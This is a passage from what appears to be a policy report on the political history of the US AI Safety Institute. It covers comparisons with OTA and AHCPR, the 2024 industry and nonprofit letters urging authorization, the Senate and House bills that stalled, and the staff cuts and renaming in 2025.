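Supporters have repeatedly tried to revive OTA or replace what it did. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to rebuild some of its capabilities by 252 votes to 115, according to AIP's *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports that amendments to fund OTA failed by 236 to 191 in 2017 and 217 to 195 in 2018. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final law left the money out. OTA's old statute made these attempts simpler because supporters could ask for an appropriation without first establishing a new agency.

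GAO took up technology assessment though no statute assigned it the task. Congress asked for the work in reports accompanying its annual spending bills, and GAO completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then opened a dedicated office with 49 analysts and announced plans to expand to 140, close to OTA's old staff limit.

In 2024 the institute was more like GAO, in that it had money for its work but no statute authorizing that work. OTA has been unfunded since 1995 even though its statute is still in force, which suggests that authorization alone would not keep the institute open.

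### Back surgeons against AHCPR

AHCPR had very different supporters and opponents. Jaggar (1995), in *Practice Guidelines*, told a House subcommittee that Congress created the agency in 1989 as the federal government's center for research on the effectiveness and outcomes of medical care. AHCPR also sponsored clinical guidelines, which advised doctors on how to treat common conditions.

In December 1994 AHCPR published a guideline advising doctors that most patients with acute low back pain would recover without surgery and did not need early scans. A team funded by the agency and led by the physician Richard Deyo had also found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins two or more vertebrae together. These findings threatened the income and reputation of surgeons who did such operations, and their professional association, the North American Spine Society, attacked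 the research. A back surgeon founded the Center for Patient Advocacy, which lobbied Congress to end AHCPR's funding. Deyo and four colleagues described the campaign in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997.

This is close to what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. Few of the patients who gained from better advice would hear of AHCPR, while the surgeons already had an association that could organize them.

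Their complaints reached a Congress that was looking for agencies to cut. The House budget plan for fiscal year 1996 included no money for AHCPR. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003) describes the agency as having narrowly escaped elimination in 1995. Its budget fell by about a fifth, from roughly $160 million in fiscal year 1995 to about $125 million the next year. An agency spokeswoman later remembered a larger cut, telling the trade magazine Managed Care (1999), "We were cut in half."

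### Who rescued AHCPR, and what it gave up

Unlike OTA, AHCPR had industry supporters with money at stake. Employers and insurers pay for operations, so they gain from research that shows which ones are unnecessary. AHCPR had been cultivating these groups before the attack. In January 1995 it announced that its advisory council would include a Fortune 500 company's health benefits manager for the first time, according to a press release carried by ScienceBlog (1995). Philip Selznick would have called this formal co-optation, though we cannot tell from the appointment alone how much influence the manager had.

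The best evidence that supporters helped comes from June 1996, when a House appropriations subcommittee cut $19 million from AHCPR's proposed budget and restored it later the same day. The agency's administrator, Clifton Gaus (1996), credited "a strong show of broad-based support from the health care industry". The quick reversal makes his explanation plausible, but he had an obvious reason to flatter the agency's allies.

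The subcommittee's chairman, the Illinois Republican John Porter, had originally proposed the restored total of $125 million, so industry was helping a legislator who already wanted to fund the agency. Porter had voted against saving OTA a year earlier, which shows that he was not generally reluctant to close research agencies. He may have supported AHCPR partly because of industry, or he may have valued medical research more than technology assessment.

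In 1996 AHCPR also ended its guideline program, which had angered the surgeons. It began paying outside centers to review the evidence on treatments and left medical societies, insurers and others to turn those reviews into recommendations. The attack may not have been the only reason, since guidelines took a long time to produce and medical societies were writing their own. But after the change the agency no longer told doctors what to do, which had been the most contentious step.

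Congress made the change more permanent in 1999, when it reauthorized the agency with overwhelming support and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping "Policy" from the name. While the bill was pending, *Managed Care* reported that Congress intended to emphasize research and steer the agency away from guidelines and anything else that might look like policymaking. Funding then recovered, and AHRQ reported a budget of $298.73 million for fiscal year 2002, nearly twice its predecessor's budget before the attack, without adjusting for inflation.

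The surgeons failed to close AHCPR but got rid of the program they disliked most. Industry supporters had less reason to fight for that program, because they could still use the agency's research and write their own rules about what to pay for. AHCPR therefore survived and recovered its funding, but lost part of its mission and some of its independence. It could still publish evidence that an operation did not work, but would no longer issue its own advice against it.

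A testing office could make a similar compromise: continue to measure what AI models can do, but let others decide whether a model is safe to release. It would keep much of its technical value and probably make fewer enemies, but the public would lose the judgment of the people who had examined the model most closely.

### How far the comparison goes

Two cases cannot show how much industry support matters, because OTA and AHCPR differed in other ways. AHCPR's budget was about seven times as large, and it awarded research grants, so universities had a direct interest in its survival. It also belonged to the executive branch, and the Clinton administration was not trying to close it, so Gaus could publicly thank its supporters for lobbying Congress without defying his superiors.

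Herdman had no such freedom, and an institute director facing a hostile secretary would have little, because the director could not easily organize companies or legislators against the official who controls the office. In this respect the institute resembles OTA more than AHCPR, even though, like AHCPR, it has industry supporters.

The 1995 attacks also needed Congress's approval, so OTA's supporters had several chances to change the result, in committee, on the floor of each house and in conference. The House did reverse itself overnight. The institute's supporters would have no such chances against a secretary's decision. Because Congress led both attacks, neither case shows how well a statute would protect an agency from a president who wanted to change its work.

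## The 2024 letters asking Congress to authorize the institute

Supporters of the institute sent Congress three joint letters in 2024. The April letter was about funding, and the July and October letters asked Congress to authorize the institute by statute. By October, several large AI developers had joined and many nonprofit groups were missing, so businesses made up a much larger share of the signers than they had in April.

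### April: money for NIST

Five organizations led the letter of 23 April: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group; BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association; the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; the Federation of American Scientists (FAS); and Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy. They wrote to the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees and of the subcommittees that handle the Commerce Department's budget.

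The signatories wanted Congress to give NIST the full $47.7 million in additional funding it had requested for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal year 2025. The request was nearly five times the $10 million Congress had just provided to set up the institute, but it covered NIST's AI work in general. The signatories did not ask for a law establishing the institute.

In the Federation of American Scientists letter (2024), the signatories complained about the recent cut to NIST's budget and about buildings in such disrepair that researchers had to improvise. They argued that NIST was impartial and good at measurement, and that any system for governing AI would first need sound tests and standards. Better funding, they said, would help the United States keep its lead in technology and give the public more reason to trust AI.

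The Senate version has 88 signatories. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*, by ARI's executive director, Gastfriend (2024), has a list with about a dozen more names, including Meta and the investment firms A.Capital, SV Angel and Madrona.

### July: a statute

ARI organized the second letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies. On 29 July they wrote to Senators Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz and Representatives Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, who led the Senate and House committees that write legislation for NIST. The Senate committee planned to consider a bill later that week that would authorize the institute, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024).

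This time the signatories asked Congress to establish the institute by statute, mostly for commercial reasons. They said that many businesses were holding back from AI because they worried about the risks of using it, and that voluntary standards would reassure them. They expected companies outside the technology industry to benefit most, since few could design their own tests. They also said that a statute would ensure companies of all sizes kept a voice in writing the standards, and that American AI companies were the best judges of which guidelines would be necessary and practical.

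The signatories also stressed that NIST had no regulatory authority. In April the organizers had described NIST's budget request as money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". The new wording may have been aimed at Republicans who were wary of regulation, though it was also more accurate.

Gastfriend counted more than 45 signatories, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) counted 50. The list has 49 names.

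### October: a deadline

ARI and ITI dated their final letter 21 October and sent it the next day. They addressed it to House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and the minority leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Mitch McConnell. By then, committees in both chambers had approved bills to authorize the institute, and the party leaders had the most say over whether either bill got a floor vote.

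The signatories asked the House and Senate to agree on a final bill before the 118th Congress ended in January. In their letter, from the trade association SIIA (2024), they emphasized that other governments were setting up their own AI safety institutes. They wrote that the United States would risk "letting other countries write the rules" if it did not lead the institutes' joint work, and that authorization would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role.

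In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called authorization an easy, bipartisan step and the most important AI policy that Congress could pass that year. The letter has 66 signatories, 32 of which had also signed both earlier letters, counting two that switched to an affiliated organization.

### Who signed and who did not

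Sorted by type, the signatories were:

| Type of signatory | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers of general-purpose models | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Other companies and investors | 30 | 14 | 30 |
| Trade associations | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Universities and their research centers | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety groups and other nonprofits | 39 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 88 | 49 | 66 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Hugging Face and Salesforce, for instance, have trained their own models but appear here among the other companies. Companies, investors and trade associations rose from 44 percent of the signatories in April to 68 percent in October, a change too large to depend on such choices.

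Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three letters. Meta signed the July and October letters and was on ARI's longer April list. Google and Anthropic signed only the October letter. A trade association such as ITI could have represented them earlier, but an association's signature is weak evidence of how much any one member cares. Apple, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, signed none of the letters.

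A.Capital and SV Angel were the only venture capital firms to sign the July and October letters. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest investors in AI, did not sign any of the three letters.

Many of the groups that signed in April but not later work on civil liberties or consumer protection, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, signed in April and July but not in October. Different organizers ran the later letters, and the groups that stopped signing may not have been asked, so their absence does not prove that they objected. Several safety groups signed every time, including the Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice and FAR AI. New signatories in October included the chipmakers AMD and Micron and the defense contractor Lockheed Martin.

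### Four reasons for different institutes

The signatories gave four main reasons for supporting the institute: certainty, influence over international standards, competitiveness and the science of safety. All four are reasons to keep some kind of institute open, but not all of them call for the same kind.

Of the four, only certainty clearly calls for a statute. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, wanted Congress to authorize the institute permanently. None of the letters described what might happen to the institute without authorization. The Center for AI Policy warned that the Commerce Department, which would soon answer to President Trump, could change or close the institute. The warning came as Congress began its lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new Congress.

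The argument about international standards is a less convincing case for a statute. NIST had worked on technical standards for more than a century and could have continued without the institute. A permanent institute might have more influence abroad, because other governments would be more willing to plan joint work with it. But they would probably care at least as much about its staff and budget. The Center for AI Policy noted that Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had all announced more money for their institutes.

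The competitiveness argument mainly supports writing guidance that a bank or retailer could use when buying an AI product. An office could write such guidance without access to unreleased frontier models. The science of safety requires more access, because researchers have to test a new model, preferably before its release, to learn whether it is dangerous.

The signatories did not have to rank these purposes. In July they described the institute's mission as advancing "responsible innovation", which could cover almost anything NIST does. The October letter was more specific, asking for an institute focused on research and on testing the safety and resilience of AI systems before deployment. None of the letters said which dangers the institute should test for, asked that it be required to publish its assessments of models, or requested protection for its director or scientific staff.

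Joint letters are usually short, and the October signatories could leave the details to the two bills. A vaguer request also attracts more signatories. But because the request was vague, they had no agreed position on how much an administration could change the institute before they should object. A secretary who kept the institute's testing and dropped much of its other work could plausibly claim to have given them what they wanted.

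### What the signatories stood to gain

Developers could gain an advantage in later debates over regulation, as well as competent testing by a single federal office. OpenAI endorsed the Senate bill the same week as the July letter, and IT Brief UK suggested that the endorsement would earn the company goodwill in Congress and a voice in future rules. OpenAI had also promised the institute early access to its next model. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* described this as a possible attempt to regain public trust.

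In March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a more concrete benefit for companies that let the institute review their models, which was protection from liability. This would include preemption, meaning that federal law would override state rules on the security of frontier models. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that avoiding the state rules should be part of the incentive to participate. The proposal shows how valuable a voluntary federal office could become to a company facing laws in many states, but it came five months after the last letter, so it does not prove what OpenAI wanted in 2024.

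Companies that use AI had a simpler interest. When NIST asked members of the institute's consortium for statements, Mastercard's chief executive wanted common standards that would let people trust the technology. Some smaller signatories also sell services that such standards could make more valuable. For example, BABL AI, which audits AI systems, told NIST that the institute's plan to develop a science of measurement matched its mission.

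Trade associations could show their members that they had influence over the standards. Universities could hope for research partnerships. The senators who requested the institute's first $10 million expected it to fund such partnerships, according to their letter on Senator Young's website.

Nonprofits wanted expert public testing for different reasons. SaferAI's founder told NIST that the most important question in AI governance was whether a frontier system was safe enough. The Leadership Conference Education Fund, a civil rights group, wanted to make sure that AI did not violate people's rights. If an administration kept testing models for their usefulness to terrorists but dropped any work on discrimination, the Education Fund would have much more reason to object than SaferAI.

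All the signatories gave up very little by signing. The letters did not commit them to share a model, pay for research or oppose a politician who ignored the request. A company also ran little risk of offending anyone important, because dozens of others had signed and Congress was considering bills from both parties. Groups that wanted binding regulation may have given up more, because they were endorsing an office that relied on voluntary cooperation.

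Giving the institute access to a model was a much larger commitment than signing a letter. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do so in August 2024. Microsoft signed all three letters and Google signed the last, but the institute did not announce testing agreements with either until May 2026.

### The consortium as a ready-made constituency

NIST began recruiting members for the institute's consortium before the institute had produced any results. Agencies usually gain supporters later, as others begin to benefit from their work.

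NIST (2023) invited any organization with relevant technical skills to apply to join a consortium. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute in kind, for example with expertise, models, data or space for visiting researchers. When Raimondo launched the consortium in February 2024, it had more than 200 members, including OpenAI, JPMorgan Chase and the New York Public Library.

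The consortium gave the institute technical help and gave members regular contact with one another and a reason to follow the institute's work. This was formal co-optation in Philip Selznick's sense. The signatories of the July letter also cited the consortium's size and its members' praise as reasons for Congress to act.

Counting affiliates, more than half of each letter's signatories were on the consortium's first membership list, from NIST (2024). These members made up 56 of the 88 signatories in April, 31 of the 49 in July and 37 of the 66 in October.

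But only 65 members, less than a third, signed at least one letter. Some of those that did not sign were public bodies, such as California's technology department, that would not normally join this kind of lobbying effort. Others had a direct interest in the institute's work, including METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that evaluate advanced models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up to work on safety. ARI, which helped lead all three letters, was not on the first membership list.

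The consortium made it easier to find supporters, but ARI and the trade associations did the political organizing. A scientist who joins a working group on measurement may have no influence over their employer's lobbyists, who may have more urgent requests to make.

Because NIST created the consortium, it could also change the terms of membership. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus toward innovation and the adoption of American AI. According to NIST, existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

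Of the 65 members that had signed a letter in 2024, 46 were on the list that NIST updated in October 2026, including all eight large developers. The 19 missing members included Hugging Face, the Free Software Foundation, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Leadership Conference's civil rights center. Some may have rejected the new terms, and others may have lost interest or never returned the paperwork. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* had described the Future of Life Institute's absence from the original list as interesting, but the group had joined by October 2026, as had xAI. The theory would predict that the developers would stay, since the changes did not threaten the work that mattered most to them.

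### Doubts about industry's motives

Some critics saw the companies' enthusiasm as a reason to distrust the institute. Paul Winfree, a former budget official in the first Trump administration, attacked the October letter in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (National Review, 2024). He called the request "classic regulatory capture", in which powerful companies shape rules for their own benefit, and feared that they would use the institute to stifle competition. He urged Congress to reject any attempt to write the institute into law.

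Winfree wrongly said that Congress had never appropriated money for the institute. The April signatories had already cited the $10 million in the fiscal year 2024 spending law, with a reference to its explanatory statement. He was right that no statute established the institute, but NIST's existing statutes made it lawful. He also wrongly described it as a regulator.

The July signatories had in effect answered the charge of capture three months earlier by pointing out that NIST does not regulate and that its standards are voluntary. They also argued that the institute would help companies too small to write their own tests. These are good replies to the claim that the largest developers were choosing their own regulator, but weaker ones to the worry that the same companies would have the most influence over voluntary standards, which legislators or courts might later treat as the measure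 of responsible conduct.

The security expert Bruce Schneier feared that voluntary arrangements would take the place of regulation, whereas Winfree feared that the institute would regulate in the companies' favor. Schneier said in TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* that the leading AI companies were "making the rules", and that AI needed binding regulation like that for airlines and drugs. The article gives the companies' membership of the consortium as one example of their influence.

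Lehane's proposal makes Schneier's concern more plausible, because under it a company could have used a voluntary federal review to avoid state rules. Still, if the institute was only a device for weakening regulation, it is hard to explain why so many safety groups signed the letters. Some of them wanted stricter rules than the companies did, and good tests would help enforce those rules too. A company's support can also be useful to the institute even if it is self-interested, since according to the constituency theory, supporters act out of self-interest.

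## The 2024 bills and why none became law

The October signatories wanted Congress to reconcile two bills, either of which would have legally required NIST to run a center for AI testing and standards. Neither the full Senate nor the full House voted on either bill.

### Two versions of the institute

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) on 18 April. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them. Five more senators sponsored it, including Schumer, the majority leader.

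The House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497), followed on 9 September. Obernolte sponsored it with Ted Lieu, a Democrat and fellow Californian, and the two leaders of the House science committee, Lucas and Lofgren.

The table compares the Senate bill as it came out of committee with the House bill as introduced. The House committee amended that bill two days later, so some details may have changed.

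| | S. 4178 | H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days | None, and only if Congress provides money |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety, and support voluntary standards |
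| Testing | Must assess AI systems, using public or volunteered information | May evaluate what AI systems can and cannot do |
| Director | No such post | The head of NIST or a designee |
| Money | No sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Expiry | None for the institute | After six years |
| Limits on its powers | No new enforcement power | No new enforcement or regulatory power, and no power to make companies share data |
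| Companies' information | Closed to everyone except the company and the institute, if the company calls it confidential | No government body may use it to regulate the company that supplied it |

The House bill left "safety" out of the name nine months before Lutnick did. Supporters of the institute did not seem to mind. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

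The House sponsors still listed safety among the center's purposes and would have required NIST to support research on safety risks. The Senate committee did the reverse, keeping "safety" in the institute's name but removing it from the list of duties. In April, Cantwell and Young had proposed research on "system and model safety" and guidelines for "safe development". The committee's version referred to "reliable and secure development" instead.

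The committee's version also lacked the April bill's provisions for a director, whom the head of NIST would appoint, and for guidelines on tracking harm from AI systems. It left out a provision allowing officials to publish reports for a general audience on tests of companies' models. One clause in the committee's version still mentions the institute's director, though the bill does not create the post.

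The Future of Life Institute compared the bills clause by clause in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It preferred the Senate bill's name for the new body, which matched the names of similar bodies abroad, but thought the House bill gave its center a broader mission with more emphasis on safety. It also worried that both bills were too indirect about testing. The Senate bill, for example, would have its institute "supporting" red teaming, while the Future of Life Institute wanted government staff to do it themselves.

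### Cruz's amendments

The Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider S. 4178 in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), and further delays followed. By late July, Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments for the session, including one that would have replaced the whole bill. An industry source told Axios that Cantwell and Cruz were negotiating over which bills to consider and how to change them (*Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI*, 2024). Some of the cuts to the April text may have been concessions to Cruz, but this is a guess.

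The committee met on 31 July. In his opening statement, which the committee posted as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products. He said the companies then placed former employees in government to write the rules and applauded the resulting bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture, a charge Paul Winfree also made in October. According to MeriTalk, Cruz also said that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from large technology companies.

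Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed the bill that week. Their support was meant to reassure senators, but Cruz saw it as a reason for suspicion.

Cruz first tried to use the bill to cancel Biden's executive order. The committee rejected that amendment 14 to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). But it accepted at least two of his other proposals. One would have required outside fellows and contractors to certify that they were not doing work reserved for government employees, and required inspectors general to audit the use of these workers every year.

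The other amendment was more contentious. It would have required the president, within seven days of the bill becoming law, to issue a directive barring federal agencies from recommending that developers design AI to avoid disparate impacts (unequal effects on different groups, intended or not). The directive would also have barred agencies from encouraging developers to check for such effects before releasing a system. One critic told IT Brew (2024) that the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill.

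The committee nevertheless approved the amended bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of who opposed it. The only nearby measure of opposition is a vote at the same session, when the committee approved the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power, by 19 votes to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

The House bill cleared committee more easily. The science committee approved it by voice vote on 11 September, two days after its introduction, along with eight other AI bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. It then stalled before reaching a floor vote.

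### The search for a must-pass bill

Supporters did not expect either bill to pass on its own. In August 2024, the law firm Mintz judged in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* that too little time remained before the election and that Schumer probably hoped to attach AI provisions to must-pass legislation, such as the annual funding and defense policy bills.

Congressional leaders were seriously considering such a package by 21 October, the date on the last joint letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024). On election day, a source told Axios that talks between Schumer and Speaker Johnson were going well. Axios's *AI regulation faces tough path post-election* (2024) named S. 4178 among the research bills under discussion.

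Some lawmakers were still optimistic after Trump's victory. In NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, Obernolte said he was "very optimistic" that Congress would authorize the institute before the session ended, possibly through the defense bill. NOTUS found that Republicans were more hopeful than Democrats.

That hope ended on 7 December, when negotiators released the final text of the defense bill without either proposal. Schumer and Johnson had not reached the deal they had been working on, Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported the next day. The bill's few AI provisions mostly concerned the military's own use of the technology. After Congress passed the bill on 18 December, Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) called these provisions the first, and probably the only, on AI to pass the 118th Congress.

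That same day, Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, four and a half months after her committee had approved it. The Congressional Budget Office also finished a cost estimate that day for H.R. 9497, which the House committee had requested on 11 September, according to LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills expired on 3 January 2025, as all unfinished bills do at the end of a Congress.

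### Weighing the explanations

After the election, Congress had little time to pass a separate bill for the institute. Axios (2024) counted only 24 legislative days left in the year, and Senate Democrats wanted to use their time to confirm judges. Supporters therefore depended on a larger bill, where a few objections could keep the institute out. But lack of time alone cannot explain why the institute was missing from the defense bill, since adding a few pages to a bill that was going to pass anyway would have taken little floor time.

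Republican objections are the best-documented reason for that exclusion. In December, Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, had kept S. 4178 and similar bills out of must-pass legislation. Cruz said the bills extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Axios gave the same explanation more than a year later, in *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Leaders are usually reluctant to add a provision to the defense bill when a senior member of the responsible committee objects, which would explain how a senator in the minority had so much influence.

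There is less evidence that other Republican leaders opposed authorizing the institute. John Thune, who was about to become majority leader, sat on the same committee. After the July session he promoted his own AI bill in a press release, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). He wanted to limit government intervention, but that does not show whether he opposed authorizing the institute. Johnson was negotiating a package that might have included the authorization. The documented objections came from Cruz and a few colleagues whom Axios did not name in its summary.

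The election probably made that objection harder to overcome. Axios pointed out that Republicans had little incentive to make deals with Democrats when they could wait a few weeks and control the Senate. The party had also promised in its platform to repeal the order behind the institute. Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee and could then write his own AI bills. These incentives make the explanation plausible, but this report has no record of any Republican changing sides because of the result. Cruz had already opposed the bill in July, and Obernolte still supported the institute after Trump won.

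Any disagreement between the House and Senate is mostly inferred from the texts of their bills. The bills differed on the name, funding, director and expiry date, but negotiators routinely settle such differences. The House's ban on using companies' information to regulate them might have been harder to resolve. The Future of Life Institute called it "highly risky" because it would stop governments at every level from acting on a danger that a company had revealed. Developers had an obvious reason to like the ban. But Axios attributed the failure to Republican hold-outs, and there is no comparable account of negotiators giving up over the wording.

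The hardest question is whether the supporters cared enough about the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped organize the letters, clearly did. MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen* lists the group's twelve bills for the lame-duck session, with S. 4178 first and H.R. 9497 second. For others, the institute was one request among several. Encode, which had signed the letters as Encode Justice, was lobbying for a comprehensive AI package. Cantwell was leading a push to include the CREATE AI Act in a year-end deal, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools*. She may well have wanted both, but as a sponsor with two requests, she had to decide which to give up first.

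Companies also had little leverage they could easily use against Cruz. He had already dismissed their endorsements as self-interest, and he would soon lead the committee that handled much of the legislation affecting them. Most of them had more to lose than to gain by fighting him over a small testing office. Their letters alone gave him no strong reason to drop his opposition, though some companies may have pressed harder in private, where lobbying largely takes place.

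The most convincing explanation is that supporters had so little time that they had to rely on a must-pass bill, and a few Republicans refused to let them use it. Because of the election, those Republicans had less to lose by refusing. They might have had more to lose if supporters had cared more about authorization, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### If either bill had become law

If Congress had passed one of the texts in December 2024, Trump could still have revoked Biden's order, but the institute would no longer have depended on it. The Senate bill would have made it illegal to close the institute without a new law. The House bill would have done the same until December 2030, as long as Congress provided money. The administration never closed the institute, even without such a law.

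Either bill would have blocked the new names of 2025 and 2026, because each specified what NIST had to call the body, and a secretary cannot change a statute on his own. The House bill, though, would have named it the "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", so Lutnick would have had little reason to complain that the name put too much emphasis on safety.

The change of mission in 2025 would have been harder to challenge. Lutnick put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness but kept voluntary testing and standards, which fit within both bills. The Senate bill would have protected more specific tasks, because under it the institute "shall carry out" a list of functions, including work on detecting AI-generated content, cooperation with foreign counterparts, and tools to protect AI systems from attack. A secretary could not have lawfully abolished these functions,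 though he or she could have neglected them.

The activities listed in the House bill were optional, since the center's work "may include" them, but a few duties were mandatory, including research on safety risks and assessments of how AI could threaten economic or national security. NIST would also have had to report the center's goals and priorities to Congress every year, giving members a regular chance to question a change of direction.

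The Senate bill would have sped up the institute's reorientation on discrimination, because Cruz's amendment would have required Biden to issue the directive in his last weeks in office, before Trump's officials had changed anything. The institute would have had "safety" in its name, but the law would have banned it from recommending some of the work that civil rights groups had wanted from it.

Neither bill would have kept Collin Burns in his job in April 2026. The Senate committee had removed the post of director, and even the April 2024 version of the bill gave the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Under the House bill, the head of NIST could have chosen a designee and later replaced them without giving a reason. The White House could have pressed the head of NIST to do so, since the president can dismiss the head of NIST. The arrangement after Chris Fall's resignation,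 with Raman running both NIST and the institute, is almost exactly what the House sponsors had proposed as the default.

Both bills would have kept the institute inside NIST, so the administration could not have moved the whole institute to the White House. But neither would have stopped officials from transferring three of its senior staff there, as The Information reported they planned to do in October 2026. The bills also would not have given the institute exclusive authority over testing, so the department could have kept it open with its statutory duties and given the most sensitive evaluations to another office.

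The decision to stop publishing model assessments in June 2026 would probably have been legal under both bills. The Senate bill would have required the institute to publish security tools and guidance, but not its findings about particular models. It would have let officials release information from companies' confidential submissions, but only in aggregated, deidentified form. The Future of Life Institute worried that someone could read "deidentified" as a ban on naming the model or its version. The bill could have made it harder to publish useful assessments from tests that relied on confidential material, even when officials wanted to.

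The same clause might also have protected the institute by making it harder for White House officials to take control of the testing. Only the company and the institute could have seen material the company had marked confidential, with no exception for the White House or national security agencies, so officials could not have lawfully demanded it. The Future of Life Institute thought this restriction went too far and wanted an exception for security threats.

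The House bill came closest to protecting publication. It would have required the center to follow scientific-integrity policies under the section of the America COMPETES Act that concerns the release of federal research results. Staff, outside researchers and members of the public could have reported violations anonymously. A scientist could have used this process to complain that officials were suppressing an unfavorable assessment. But it is unclear whether declining to publish an optional report would have counted as a violation, and the bill gave nobody the power to order its release.

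## Staff cuts, a new name and a new mission in early 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, the institute kept its staff, its agreements with developers and its place inside NIST. It then faced two different threats. In February, a government-wide campaign to cut federal jobs looked likely to leave it with almost no staff. In June, Lutnick changed its name and mission. Supporters protested against the cuts, but two of the organizations that had led the April 2024 letter welcomed the new mission.

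### An institute without a director

Several advocacy groups backed the nomination of Lutnick, who would soon control the institute. Axios (2025) reported in early February that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Policy, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Progress had written to the Senate to support him. They praised his positions on export controls and NIST's standards work, among other things.

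Lutnick had given them some reason for optimism. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) quotes him telling senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST was "an essential hub of knowledge". He wanted the United States to set AI standards for the world with the same "light-touch model" it had used for cybersecurity. He could do all of that without keeping a separate institute for AI safety.

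Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February. NIST's own director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither organization had a permanent director when reports of large cuts appeared.

Interest in AI safety was also fading abroad. The institute did not take part in an international AI summit in Paris that month, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would stop working on bias and disinformation. Lutnick made a similar change four months later. Since Britain had already done so, lobbying by American companies is at most part of the explanation.

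### From 500 expected dismissals to 73

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs and that the cuts would gut the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500, but said officials had not yet settled the scope. Losing 500 people would have cut NIST's staff of roughly 3,400 by about 15 percent. The institute stood to lose a far larger share of its staff, because federal probation typically lasts a year and most of them had been there for less time than that.

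The administration was dismissing probationary workers across the government, not just at the institute, as part of a cost-cutting drive by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led. Musk's company xAI had stayed out of the institute's consortium, but a general rule about probationary staff explains the danger without assuming he held a grudge. Any office that had recently hired most of its staff would have been in the same position, regardless of its outside support. The personnel rule was enough to make the institute vulnerable, although studies of agency survival usually attribute the vulnerability of young agencies to their politics.

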